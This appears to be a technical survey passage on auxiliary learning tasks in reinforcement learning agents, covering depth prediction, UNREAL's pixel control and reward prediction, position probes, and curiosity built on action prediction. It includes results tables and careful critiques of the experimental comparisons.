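Some more recent systems use true depth as an input, but only during training. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) trains a drone policy that sees only colour images, while the value estimate, which is needed only in training, receives true depth. Removing depth from the value estimate lowered the reward by 20%. With depth included, the colour-only policy earned about as much reward as a policy that received true depth.

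*DAVIS* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that plays soccer using a depth camera. Since depth is already an input, the auxiliary heads instead learn from simulator labels to predict each relevant object's 3D position and whether it is visible. The policy also takes this information as an input. Early in training it receives the true positions, which the designers gradually replace with the heads' predictions so that the finished robot needs only its camera. Because the policy relies on these predictions, the heads can't be removed after training, as most auxiliary heads can.

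### Bands or exact distances

Mirowski and colleagues first tried to predict depth by regression, with a squared-error loss on the exact value. Predicting which band the depth fell into worked better in Random Goal 2 and, they report, in other mazes too.

One reason is that a head that predicts bands can represent uncertainty. Suppose a point in the image lies on the edge of a wall, and as far as the network can tell, its depth is equally likely to be 0.1 (the wall) or 0.9 (the corridor behind it). Predicting the average, 0.5, minimizes the expected squared error but is certainly wrong. A head that predicts bands can give each possibility a probability of one half. Bands also discard detail that the agent may not need, which can make the task quicker to learn. The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of using bands, because an earlier regression head predicted 128 values and the band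 version predicts 64.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) similarly reports large gains in many reinforcement learning tasks from training value estimates by classification instead of squared error. It attributes the gains to more expressive representations and better handling of noisy, shifting targets. Those experiments changed the main loss, but the same advantages could apply to an auxiliary one.

A closer parallel is *QDepth-VLA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which added depth prediction to a model that learns from demonstrations to turn images and instructions into robot arm movements. The model learned to predict each depth map as a compressed grid of codes from a vocabulary of 256. Its average success rate on four simulated tasks was 68.5%, compared with 65.6% without the depth loss. Predicting depth pixel by pixel instead lowered the rate to 64.6%, so depth prediction can fail to help when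 the target is badly encoded.

The same experiment shows how easily an auxiliary loss can be credited with gains that come from something else. The average success rate was 60.0% without the extra branch that predicts depth. Adding the branch but not training it on depth raised the rate to 65.6%, and the depth loss added only another 2.9 points. The loss helped with placing a carrot and an eggplant, but the model did better without it at placing a spoon and stacking blocks.

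### Probing for position

Mirowski and colleagues tested whether the maze agent's memory contained its position, which neither auxiliary task requires the agent to predict. They trained a linear probe to predict the agent's current square from the output of its last LSTM. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time in the small mazes and less often in the others. The table shows the best single agent of each kind.

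| Maze | Probe accuracy, plain LSTM agent | Probe accuracy, D2 agent | Score, plain LSTM agent | Score, D2 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static 1 | 88.6% | 95.4% | 110 | 122 |
| Static 2 | 80.4% | 94.0% | 155 | 202 |
| Random Goal 1 | 51.1% | 85.5% | 66 | 91 |
| Random Goal 2 | 33.4% | 72.4% | 51 | 109 |
| I-maze | 87.8% | 62.3% | 203 | 269 |

In the first four mazes, the agent whose position a probe could decode more accurately from its memory also scored higher. In the I-maze, the agent with the lower probe accuracy scored higher. A navigation agent that predicted depth and loop closure showed the same reversal there. The probe was right only 68.5% of the time, but the agent scored 252 points to the plain agent's 203. Reward clipping, which limits the size of large rewards during training, can't explain that result, because these two agents both used it.

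Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the maze's symmetry is responsible. Its two ends look almost the same, and the routes to diagonally opposite arms use the same movements, such as going straight and then turning left twice. An agent that knows which movements to make doesn't need to know which end it is at. When they plotted the activity of the LSTM that determines the policy, they found four clusters in the plain agent, one for each goal location, and two in the navigation agent, one for each pair of diagonally opposite arms.

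Another possible explanation is that the navigation agent stored its position in its lower LSTM, which the probe didn't read. The probe had access to all of the plain agent's memory, because that agent has only one LSTM, but it read only the upper of the navigation agent's two. Mirowski and colleagues think the lower LSTM also supplied the information about which goal was current.

More information about the world doesn't make a representation better for the task. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) found similarly selective memory in agents that sensed only their own movement. These agents had no auxiliary task, yet they reached 95% of their goals in unfamiliar houses, and the researchers could decode a map of free space from their memory. The map left out detours that were no longer relevant to reaching the goal.

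Conversely, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that language models encode properties of sentences that their task doesn't require, including properties that the researchers had distributed at random in the data.

Probing for position is still informative when the task depends on it. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) describes agents that solve sliding-tile puzzles from images. The more accurately a probe could recover the arrangement of the tiles from an agent's encoder, the less experience the agent had needed (correlation −0.81). The right move in such a puzzle depends on where the tiles are, whereas many pairs of positions in the I-maze call for the same move. It therefore makes sense to probe for something closer to the decision, as the probes for reward and an expert's next action mentioned earlier do. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations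 for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed those probes and noted that earlier studies that probed for object locations had not shown any correlation with performance.

To show that an agent uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their probes revealed where the agent was going to push each box, and they could make it form and carry out a different plan by altering the parts of its memory that held this information. Mirowski and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

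### More than faster learning?

An agent with a depth head gets roughly twice as many gradient updates per frame, one from the main loss and one from the auxiliary loss, so its advantage might come just from more training. To test this, Mirowski and colleagues trained the plain LSTM agent in Random Goal 2 for twice as long. After 240 million frames it scored 90 points, below the 103 points the D2 agent reached after 120 million. They concluded that auxiliary tasks "do more than simply accelerate training".

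The plain agent had one advantage in this comparison, because doubling its frames gave it twice as much experience as well as twice as many updates. But besides lacking the depth head, it had one LSTM instead of two, didn't receive its velocity, last action or last reward, and trained with clipped rewards.

The architecture and inputs probably explain little of the gap. The navigation agent without auxiliary tasks has both LSTMs and all three inputs, but its area under the curve in this maze was 37.0, compared with 37.5 for the plain agent. The architecture and inputs could still matter in longer training or in combination with a depth head.

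Some of the difference in final score may come from reward clipping. Mirowski and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.3 or 0.5 and then capped them at 1, which they acknowledge leads to slightly worse policies. With a factor of 0.5, an apple counts as 0.5 and a goal as 1, so a goal is worth only twice as much as an apple instead of ten times. The baselines needed clipping to stay stable, whereas predicting depth allowed agents to learn from the full rewards.

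The plain agent was also still improving. Between 120 and 240 million frames, its score rose from 57 to 90 while the D2 agent's rose from 103 to 114, narrowing the gap from 46 points to 24. The plain agent's probe accuracy nearly doubled over the same period, from 33.4% to 64.1%, so it was evidently learning some of the same things from reward alone, only later. Even after twice as much training, its score was still below the D2 agent's at 120 million frames. The experiment doesn't show that the plain agent would have levelled off at a lower score. Testing that would take a longer run and a baseline that differs only in the depth head.

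For each agent and maze in this comparison, Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 copies with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, and averaged only the best five. If results follow a normal distribution, the best 5 of 64 lie on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so this selection raises the average more for methods whose results vary more from run to run. Selection probably didn't create the advantage of the agents with auxiliary tasks, because Mirowski and colleagues also plotted all 64 runs in order of performance for three of the mazes, and a larger share of those agents' runs reached high results. Still, the averages show what a designer can expect after a broad search, and a single attempt would usually do worse.

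### New mazes

Each agent in these experiments was tested in the layout it had trained in, so its good navigation could depend on having learned that maze. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained a simplified version of the agent with both depth heads and loop closure on up to 1,000 mazes and tested it on 100 new ones. Their version didn't receive its velocity as an input, so the loop label relied on information the agent didn't have.

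The agent returned to the goal faster than it had first found it when the layout was familiar and only the goal moved, but not when the maze was new. Dhiman and colleagues then tested it in a simple square maze with two routes to the goal, where it took the shorter one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Training on more mazes improved the average reward up to about 100 mazes but not beyond. They attribute this to the agent learning a general way to explore rather than a way to use what it found. They didn't train a version without the auxiliary tasks, so the tasks may have improved that exploration, but predicting depth and loop closure was not enough to teach the agent to map an unfamiliar maze.

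## 3D mazes and Atari: controlling pixels and predicting reward

The enemy label in Doom and the depth values in the mazes both came from a game engine. In late 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues introduced UNREAL ("unsupervised reinforcement and auxiliary learning"), an agent whose extra targets all come from its own observations, actions and rewards. It can therefore train wherever a plain A3C agent can.

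UNREAL is built on an A3C agent with a convolutional encoder and one LSTM, which also receives the agent's last action and last reward. Three losses join the usual one:

L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_PC Σ L_Q + λ_RP L_RP + λ_VR L_VR

The sum is the pixel control loss, which trains the agent to change each small patch of the screen. L_RP is the loss for predicting the next reward, and L_VR is the loss for value replay, which trains the value estimate again on stored experience. Jaderberg and colleagues set λ_RP and λ_VR to 1. They drew λ_PC at random for each run, between 0.01 and 0.1 on 3D levels and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where games differ in how much the screen changes.

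The A3C loss uses only fresh experience, because its policy update assumes that the current policy chose the actions. The three added losses use a replay buffer of the agent's latest 2,000 steps. Every 20 steps, when A3C makes its update, the agent also samples from the buffer and trains on these losses.

### Learning to change the picture

Jaderberg and colleagues trained the agent to control pixel changes because changes on the screen often coincide with important events. In a blog post about the work, they compare the task to a baby learning to control its hands by moving them and watching what happens.

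The agent sees an image of 84 × 84 pixels. Pixel control uses the central 80 × 80 and divides it into a 20 × 20 grid of cells, each 4 × 4 pixels. At every step, each cell has a pseudo-reward equal to the absolute difference between the new frame and the previous one, averaged over the cell's pixels and colour channels. A cell that goes from a uniform brightness of 0.2 to 0.5 has a pseudo-reward of 0.3, and a cell that doesn't change has a pseudo-reward of 0.

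Each cell therefore defines a small reinforcement learning problem of its own: which actions would make this patch change the most over time? The agent learns the answer by Q-learning, with the loss

L_Q = (rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))²

where r is the cell's pseudo-reward and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that a cell changes by 0, 0.3 and 0.1 over three steps, and that the network estimates a value of 1.0 for the best action after that. The target is 0 + 0.27 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 1.08. If the current estimate is 0.8, the loss is 0.28², or about 0.078.

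On the 3D levels the agent has 17 actions, and the head outputs one value per action for each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, or 6,800 values in total. A deconvolutional network, which expands a vector into a grid, computes these values from the LSTM's output, so the gradient passes through the LSTM as well as the encoder, as it did with the D2 depth head. Each replayed step directly corrects the 400 values for the action the agent took, one per cell.

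The main policy chooses every action, so the agent never follows the 400 policies that these values define. The pixel-control head learns about them off-policy, meaning from the recorded behaviour of a different policy. Q-learning allows this because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent did next. With n real steps in the target, the method is only approximate, since the first n pseudo-rewards still result from the main policy's actions. That matters little here, because the agent never uses the values to choose an action.

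Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a variant called feature control, in which the pseudo-reward is the activation of a unit inside the agent's own network. They used the units of the second convolutional layer, of which there are 32 × 9 × 9 = 2,592. They reasoned that a trained network extracts features relevant to the task, so these features might be worth learning to control.

### Predicting reward from a balanced sample

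The reward-prediction head receives three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. It trains with a cross-entropy loss, as the enemy head in Doom did. Each frame passes through the shared encoder, and the head combines the three outputs in a hidden layer of 128 units. The head bypasses the LSTM, so it trains only the encoder. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted an easy task, with a short history and a one-step prediction, so that the encoder would quickly learn to recognise what comes just before a reward.

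When reward is sparse, a head that always predicts zero is almost always right. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore draw half of the training samples from steps with a reward. If 1% of steps carry reward, a full buffer of 2,000 steps contains 20 rewarding ones. Balanced sampling picks each of these with a probability of 0.5/20, or 2.5%, which is 50 times the 0.05% probability under uniform sampling. It picks each of the other 1,980 steps about half as often as uniform sampling would.

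Fitting a value estimate to the balanced sample would make it too optimistic. If every reward is 1 point and the agent is rewarded on 1% of steps in its real experience, the average reward per step is 0.01 there and 0.5 in the balanced sample, so an estimate of immediate reward fitted to the sample would be 50 times too high on average. In UNREAL, the balanced sample affects only the encoder's features, shifting them towards whatever distinguishes rewarding moments. The value head learns what value to assign to those features from samples in their natural proportions.

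Balanced sampling still needs some reward to work with. If the latest 2,000 steps contain none, every correct answer is zero.

### Replaying the value estimate

For value replay, the agent draws 20-step sequences from the buffer, without favouring rewarding ones, and repeats A3C's value update on them. The sequences start at random points, so the n-step returns end at different steps than they did in the original update.

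Jaderberg and colleagues count value replay among their auxiliary tasks, but it trains the same head as A3C's existing value loss, on the same kind of target. Because it adds training on the main task but nothing new to predict, it is a useful control for measuring how much an agent gains from replaying experience alone.

### Thirteen 3D levels

Jaderberg and colleagues trained UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, the platform later released as DeepMind Lab. Six are mazes with a fixed layout, and in three of these the goal moves between episodes. Three more levels generate a new maze for every episode. In the remaining four, the agent collects fruit or plays laser tag against bots.

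The table shows average scores as a percentage of an expert human's score, taken from the published version of Jaderberg and colleagues' paper. They trained each agent with roughly 50 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate.

| Agent | Average of the best three runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 54% | not given |
| A3C + value replay | 57% | 29% |
| A3C + reward prediction | 72% | 38% |
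| A3C + reward prediction + value replay | 79% | 41% |
| A3C + pixel control | 81% | 45% |
| UNREAL (all three) | 87% | 53% |

UNREAL's mean score was 87%, 1.6 times A3C's 54%, although Jaderberg and colleagues write that UNREAL more than doubled A3C's mean. The median did double, from 45% to 92%.

The gain in learning speed was larger. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth of the steps, and in one maze with a moving goal it did so 18 times as fast. Both speedups are measured in steps of experience. The saving in computing time is smaller because UNREAL makes several additional updates for every A3C update.

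The headline scores come from the best three runs at each point in training. Someone who trained UNREAL once with random settings could expect a score of 53% rather than 87%. But picking the best runs doesn't explain UNREAL's advantage over A3C plus value replay, since UNREAL scored 1.5 times as much in the best runs and 1.8 times as much across all runs.

In the best runs, value replay alone added 3 points to A3C's score, so most of UNREAL's gain must come from the new targets rather than from replaying old experience. Reward prediction alone added 18 points and pixel control alone added 27. The three gains sum to 48 points, but UNREAL gained only 33, which suggests that the encoder learns some of the same things from each task. Adding the other two losses to an agent with pixel control raised its score by only 6 points.

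### Atari

On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, against 592% for the best earlier agent in the comparison, a variant of DQN. The same agent without pixel control averaged 861%, so pixel control accounted for little of the gain.

A mean over Atari games also depends heavily on a few of them. When Jaderberg and colleagues evaluated the best UNREAL agent for each game separately, the mean was 1,453% of the human score and the median was 331%. James Bond alone, where the agent scored 20,572%, accounts for 361 percentage points of that mean. The agent scored 0% in Enduro and Venture, and 69% in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards.

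### Control, prediction and reconstruction

The ablations show that pixel control helped on the 3D levels, but not whether the agent had to learn control or whether any loss based on pixels would have worked. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave the A3C agent one of three extra tasks:

- reconstruct the input image
- predict how much the image is about to change, which amounts to predicting the immediate pseudo-reward
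- learn to control the change, as in UNREAL.

They tuned the learning rate and the auxiliary weight separately for each version and plotted the five best settings. They say the test covered three navigation levels, but the plotted curves are from two, one with a moving goal and one with a new maze in every episode.

Controlling pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting them and then by reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up learning at first, but the agent's final score was lower than that of A3C with no auxiliary task.

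Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely visible. Even when visible, they may be small. An apple that covers 10 × 10 pixels takes up 1.4% of an 84 × 84 image, so a network can reconstruct the scene almost perfectly while leaving out the apple.

They did not test this explanation, for instance by giving the pixels around apples more weight or by probing the encoder for information about apples. The explanation also doesn't account for the whole ranking. The same apple covers only about 1.6% of the area used for pixel control, and when the agent turns, every textured wall in view changes too. Pixel control must therefore also train mostly on walls, yet it helped the most.

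The comparison between predicting change and controlling it has a different problem, because the prediction task covers only one step, while the values in pixel control add up changes over many steps. The advantage could therefore come from learning control or from the longer time horizon. Training the agent to predict the discounted sum of future changes under its main policy, with no maximum over actions, could separate the two explanations, but Jaderberg and colleagues do not report such a test.

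Feature control did only slightly worse than pixel control on the level with new mazes. This preliminary result suggests that the pseudo-reward doesn't have to be based on pixels.

### Reward prediction against depth prediction

Mirowski and colleagues added UNREAL's reward-prediction task to their own maze agent, so it can be compared with depth prediction in the same architecture. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over the best five runs. "Depth" is the version with the depth-prediction head on the upper LSTM, called D2 above.

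| Maze | No auxiliary task | Reward prediction | Depth | Reward prediction and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 | 191.8 |
| Static 1 | 60.1 | 86.9 | 104.3 | 105.1 |
| Static 2 | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 | 155.5 |
| Random Goal 1 | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Random Goal 2 | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 | 80.1 |

Reward prediction helped in four of the five mazes, raising the area under the learning curve by 85% in Random Goal 2, but it lowered the area by 11% in the I-maze. Mirowski and colleagues do not explain the drop. The goal in the I-maze is hidden in an alcove, so recognising it on sight doesn't help the agent choose which arm to enter. However, this would better explain a lack of improvement than a decline.

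Reward prediction did worse than depth prediction in every maze. Adding it to depth prediction changed little, with results between 6% lower and 2% higher than with depth prediction alone.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of predicting depth, because the agents trained on different rewards. The two agents that predicted depth learned from the full rewards, while the agent with no auxiliary task and the one that predicted only reward learned from clipped rewards. Clipping removes most of the difference in reward between an apple and a goal, so it may have hurt the performance of the reward-prediction agent.

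The heads were also attached in different places. The reward head was on the convolutional encoder, so the fairer comparison is with the D1 agent, whose depth head was there too. D1 was still well ahead of reward prediction in the static mazes and the I-maze, but it was only slightly ahead in Random Goal 1 (57.6 against 54.4) and slightly behind in Random Goal 2 (66.0 against 68.3). Much of the advantage of depth in the mazes with moving goals therefore seems to come from where the head was attached.

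The advantage also depended on the task. On the two levels with lemons, where finding a route hardly matters, Mirowski and colleagues found no major difference between predicting depth and predicting reward. Those levels require the agent to recognise valuable objects, which reward prediction trains directly. Reward prediction also needs no access to the renderer.

### What later agents kept

Some later large agents kept parts of UNREAL. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes agents that played Capture the Flag in teams on DeepMind Lab maps and won more often than human players. Their training loss included pixel control and reward prediction.

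In the same work, a plain UNREAL agent that played against itself and received a reward only for winning or losing learned nothing, even with these tasks. A game lasts 4,500 actions, and this reward arrives only at the end. The successful agents also received rewards for events during the game, such as picking up the opposing team's flag, and a search over a population of 30 agents adjusted how much each event counted. The comparison agents differed from the successful agents in their rewards, training scheme and memory, so the results don't show how much pixel control contributed to the latter's success.

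Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, measured the effect of pixel control in a large agent. They trained a single network on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks at once. Their method, PopArt, rescales each task's returns so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the updates. They added pixel control to this agent without UNREAL's other two losses, using a discount factor of 0.9 and an 18 × 24 grid to fit the wider images.

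With pixel control, the agent needed about 2 billion frames to match the score it otherwise reached after 10 billion. Pixel control added little computation, partly because the many copies of the agent that gathered experience did not run the pixel-control head, which only the central learner used. Pixel control also improved a version of the agent that did not use PopArt.

*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described pixel control as the leading self-supervised task on these 30 levels and introduced an alternative, PBL. PBL trains the agent to predict learned features of its observations up to 20 steps ahead, given the actions it takes in between. Averaged over 16 runs, PBL scored higher than pixel control throughout training. It did better on most individual levels and about as well on the rest.

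PBL involves no control, so these experiments bear on the question that the three-way test left open. When the agent predicted only one step ahead, it did as well as with pixel control, and it improved as the predictions reached further. Simcore DRAW, which trains a model to generate future frames, also beat pixel control, though by less than PBL did, so predicting whole images does not always hurt. When the outputs of a random, untrained network replaced the learned features, the agent was slightly behind pixel control during training but reached the same final score. An agent can apparently get the benefit of pixel control by predicting the consequences of its actions, without also learning which actions change the pixels most.

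The same researchers trained one agent on all 57 Atari games and found that auxiliary tasks, including pixel control, improved the median score little or not at all. Pixel control also made only a small difference to UNREAL's Atari scores. The researchers suggest this is because an Atari screen shows nearly everything the agent needs to know, while an agent in a 3D level has to remember what is out of view.

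Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, trained an agent to predict random features of future observations, conditional on random sequences of actions. These predictions were competitive with pixel control as auxiliary tasks on both Atari and DeepMind Lab. In another experiment, they trained the layers that compute the representation only on the auxiliary tasks, blocking updates from the main loss. This agent still outperformed an actor-critic baseline that trained all of its layers on reward.

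## Predicting one's own actions, and curiosity built on it

UNREAL took its extra targets from the pixels and rewards in the agent's records, which also contain every action the agent took. In action prediction, also called inverse dynamics, a network takes two consecutive observations and predicts which action led from the first to the second. Researchers have used this task as an ordinary auxiliary loss and as the basis for a kind of artificial curiosity, in which the agent earns intrinsic reward for reaching situations it predicts badly.

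### A label in every record

The encoder φ turns each observation into a vector, and a head takes both vectors and outputs a probability for every possible action. The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −log p(aₜ | φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊₁)).

The label costs nothing because the agent chose the action itself.

Action prediction is attractive mainly because the encoder can leave out details that don't help identify the action. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. When the agent turns left, the whole scene shifts to the right, and that shift identifies the action. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so representing them doesn't lower the loss. A network trained to predict the next image would have to predict how every leaf moves.

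Representing the leaves doesn't raise the loss either. Action prediction allows an encoder to discard irrelevant detail, but a large encoder may keep it anyway unless the designer limits how much information the vector can hold.

Some actions have no visible effect. If the agent is against a wall, for example, walking forward looks the same as standing still. Shelhamer and colleagues trained networks to identify the actions of a random policy in six Atari games. Accuracy was 34.9% in Pong, where guessing gives 16.7%, and 25.5% in Seaquest, where guessing gives 5.6%. In Q*bert it was 17.5%, barely above the 16.7% for guessing. They point out that a network can learn useful features from a task it performs badly.

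### Atari: before training or during it

Shelhamer and colleagues first used action prediction for pre-training, on the fixed set of random play described earlier. They compared it with predicting reward, finding which frame in a short sequence they had replaced with one from a nearby moment, and reconstructing the image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a small vector and rebuilds it from that vector. The table gives the final score after ordinary reinforcement learning, as a percentage of the score without pre-training. The "combined" column shows pre-training on every task except the VAE.

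| Game | Action prediction | Reward prediction | Swapped frame | VAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 97% | 101% | 105% | 82% | 111% |
| Seaquest | 101% | 100% | 101% | 99% | 102% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 91% | 102% | 107% | 105% |
| BeamRider | 96% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 99% |
| Breakout | 102% | 96% | 37% | 62% | 110% |

Action prediction had little effect on the final score, whereas two of the other tasks greatly lowered it in BeamRider and Breakout. Pre-training helped mainly by speeding up learning. With the combined tasks, the area under the learning curve was on average 1.3 times the baseline's over all of training and 2.7 times over the first 10 million updates.

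Shelhamer and colleagues then trained the auxiliary losses jointly with the main one, on samples from a small store of recent experience. They show a comparison with pre-training only for Pong, where joint training was at least as efficient for every auxiliary task. The difference mattered most for action prediction, which didn't help as pre-training but improved on the baseline when trained jointly. They attribute this to the data, which in joint training comes from what the agent currently encounters rather than from random play. Because the baseline already reaches the maximum score in Pong, any improvement there can only be in learning speed.

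### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors can lead it to explore a new room, but it can also draw the agent to a tree in the wind, which is useless. To solve this problem, Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module measures the error in a feature space trained by action prediction. These features should contain little information about the tree, because its movement doesn't help predict the agent's actions.

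The module has an encoder φ and two heads. The action head receives φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and learns to predict the action, with the cross-entropy loss L_I. (Here sₜ is a stack of the last four frames.) The forward head f receives φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts the next feature vector, with the loss

L_F = ½‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

The intrinsic reward is the same error multiplied by a scaling factor η:

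rⁱₜ = (η/2)‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

Suppose the encoder has only two features. The forward head predicts (0.3, 0.5) for the next step, and the encoder then outputs (0.7, 0.2). The differences are 0.4 and −0.3, so the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the agent receives a reward of (η/2) × 0.25 = 0.125η. As the forward head gets better at predicting steps like this one, their reward shrinks, and the agent has to go elsewhere to get more.

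The agent maximises the sum of this reward and the environment's reward, rₜ = rⁱₜ + rᵉₜ. Pathak and colleagues write the whole problem as minimising

−λ E[Σ rₜ] + (1 − β)L_I + βL_F

with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, so action prediction counts four times as much as forward prediction. The forward loss alone would have a trivial solution. If the encoder mapped every observation to the same vector, the next vector would be perfectly predictable and L_F would be zero. But the action head could then do no better than guess from how often the agent takes each action, so the action-prediction loss works against this collapse.

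The policy is an A3C network with four convolutional layers and an LSTM. The module's encoder has four convolutional layers of the same shape but shares no weights with the policy. No gradient from either prediction reaches the policy, so the predictions can influence it only through the reward. The results that follow are therefore evidence about which prediction errors make a good reward, not about whether action prediction gives a policy better features, which Shelhamer and colleagues tested.

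Intrinsic reward could help both by leading the agent to new places and by giving the main loss something to learn from on almost every step. To check that the second effect alone was not enough, Pathak and colleagues replaced the module's output with random noise from several distributions. None of those agents reached the goal in the navigation task.

### Finding the vest in Doom

The task takes place in nine Doom rooms joined by corridors. The agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for finding a vest, which ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after 2,100 steps. Pathak and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing where the agent starts. In the "dense" setting it starts at random in one of 17 places, some near the vest. In the "sparse" setting it always starts in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse"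 setting it starts 350 steps away.

Pathak and colleagues compared the module with plain A3C and with a version that predicts the next image and receives its pixel error as reward. In the dense setting, the agent with the full module learned much faster than plain A3C and also did better than the pixel version. They suggest that the pixel version suffers here because the rooms have different wall textures, and with 17 starting places it has to learn to predict all of them at once. In the sparse setting, plain A3C never found the vest, while the full module and the pixel version both solved the task at about the same speed. In the very sparse setting, plain A3C and the pixel version always failed, while the full module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, or two of the three runs each method had.

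Pathak and colleagues also list results from other work on the sparse setting. VIME, an exploration method that rewards the agent for gaining information about the environment's dynamics, averaged 46.1%, compared with 26.0% for the algorithm it was built on. The module averaged 100%. The underlying algorithms differ, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the two exploration methods alone.

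A further test replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The full module still solved the sparse setting, but the pixel version, which had solved it without noise, struggled. White noise keeps the pixel error high however long the agent trains. If each noisy pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the best prediction is always 0.5, and the average squared error stays at 1/12. The extra error from an unfamiliar room is then hard to detect in the total.

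This is a fairly mild test of robustness. The noise fills the same part of the image wherever the agent goes, so it cannot attract the agent to any particular place. It is also unrelated to the agent's actions, so it is the kind of distraction that action prediction should filter out.

### Exploring without a score

Pathak and colleagues also trained agents on intrinsic reward alone. In Doom, the agent learned to follow corridors and often reached the rooms farthest from its starting point, while an agent acting at random tended to get stuck against walls. In Super Mario Bros., the agent got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward from the game for doing so, probably because dying prevented it from seeing new parts of the level. It did not get past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses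 to cross. Because the agent always fell in, it had no experience of anything beyond the pit and therefore no intrinsic reward that could teach it to jump.

The agent was moved from the first level to the next two to test whether it had learned a general skill. The table gives the average distance it covered on those two levels; on the first level, the average was 711. None of these agents received reward from the game.

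| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, for longer (3.5 million on Level 2, 5 million on Level 3) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

Level 3 takes place in daylight, like Level 1, and the policy transferred well without further training. Level 2 takes place at night, and the policy failed there until the agent trained on that level. Further training on Level 3 made the agent worse. It could not get past one difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so its intrinsic reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated. Any reward based on prediction error will fade as predictions improve, leaving an agent with no other reward without a signal to maintain its behaviour.

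In Doom, an agent first trained without external reward on one map, then continued on another map with different textures and the vest as the goal. In the very sparse setting, it learned faster and reached a higher final score than an agent that had trained with the module on the second map from the start. The pixel version failed completely.

### Fifty-four environments

Pathak also worked on a much larger test, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Burda and colleagues trained agents on intrinsic reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game's score only to evaluate them. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, because it can give away the goal. In Breakout, for instance, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, dying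 only returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has already learned to predict.

The test was designed to find out which feature space is best for measuring the prediction error. Burda and colleagues argue that good features should be compact, should contain everything important, and should be stable, since a forward model learns more slowly when its targets keep changing. They compared four options:

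- raw pixels, which omit nothing and never change but are far from compact
- the features of a VAE, which are compact and omit little but change during training
- the features of an action-prediction network, which are compact but change during training and may omit something important
- the outputs of a network with random weights that never change, which are stable but may also omit something important.

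Pixels did badly everywhere. VAE features did no better than random or action-prediction features, and sometimes worse. Agents with action-prediction features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Over most of training, the shares were about 71% and 67%. Action-prediction features beat random features in about 26 of the 48 games (55%). Tossing a coin for each game would often give 26 or more, so this is no real evidence that action prediction improved on random features.

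Most of the benefit of curiosity in these games therefore seems not to depend on what the encoder has learned. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that predictions of random features make good auxiliary tasks. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are so simple that a random network preserves enough of their content. Their agent with random features, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Mario, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It trained far longer than the earlier agent that covered a third of the first level, and it used a newer learning algorithm, so the improvement is weak evidence about the features.

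Intrinsic reward led to high scores in games where exploring also earns points. In Breakout, each brick removed earns points and creates a new, less predictable pattern. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, and its score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke down. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey and Atlantis, exploring did not help the score, and a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

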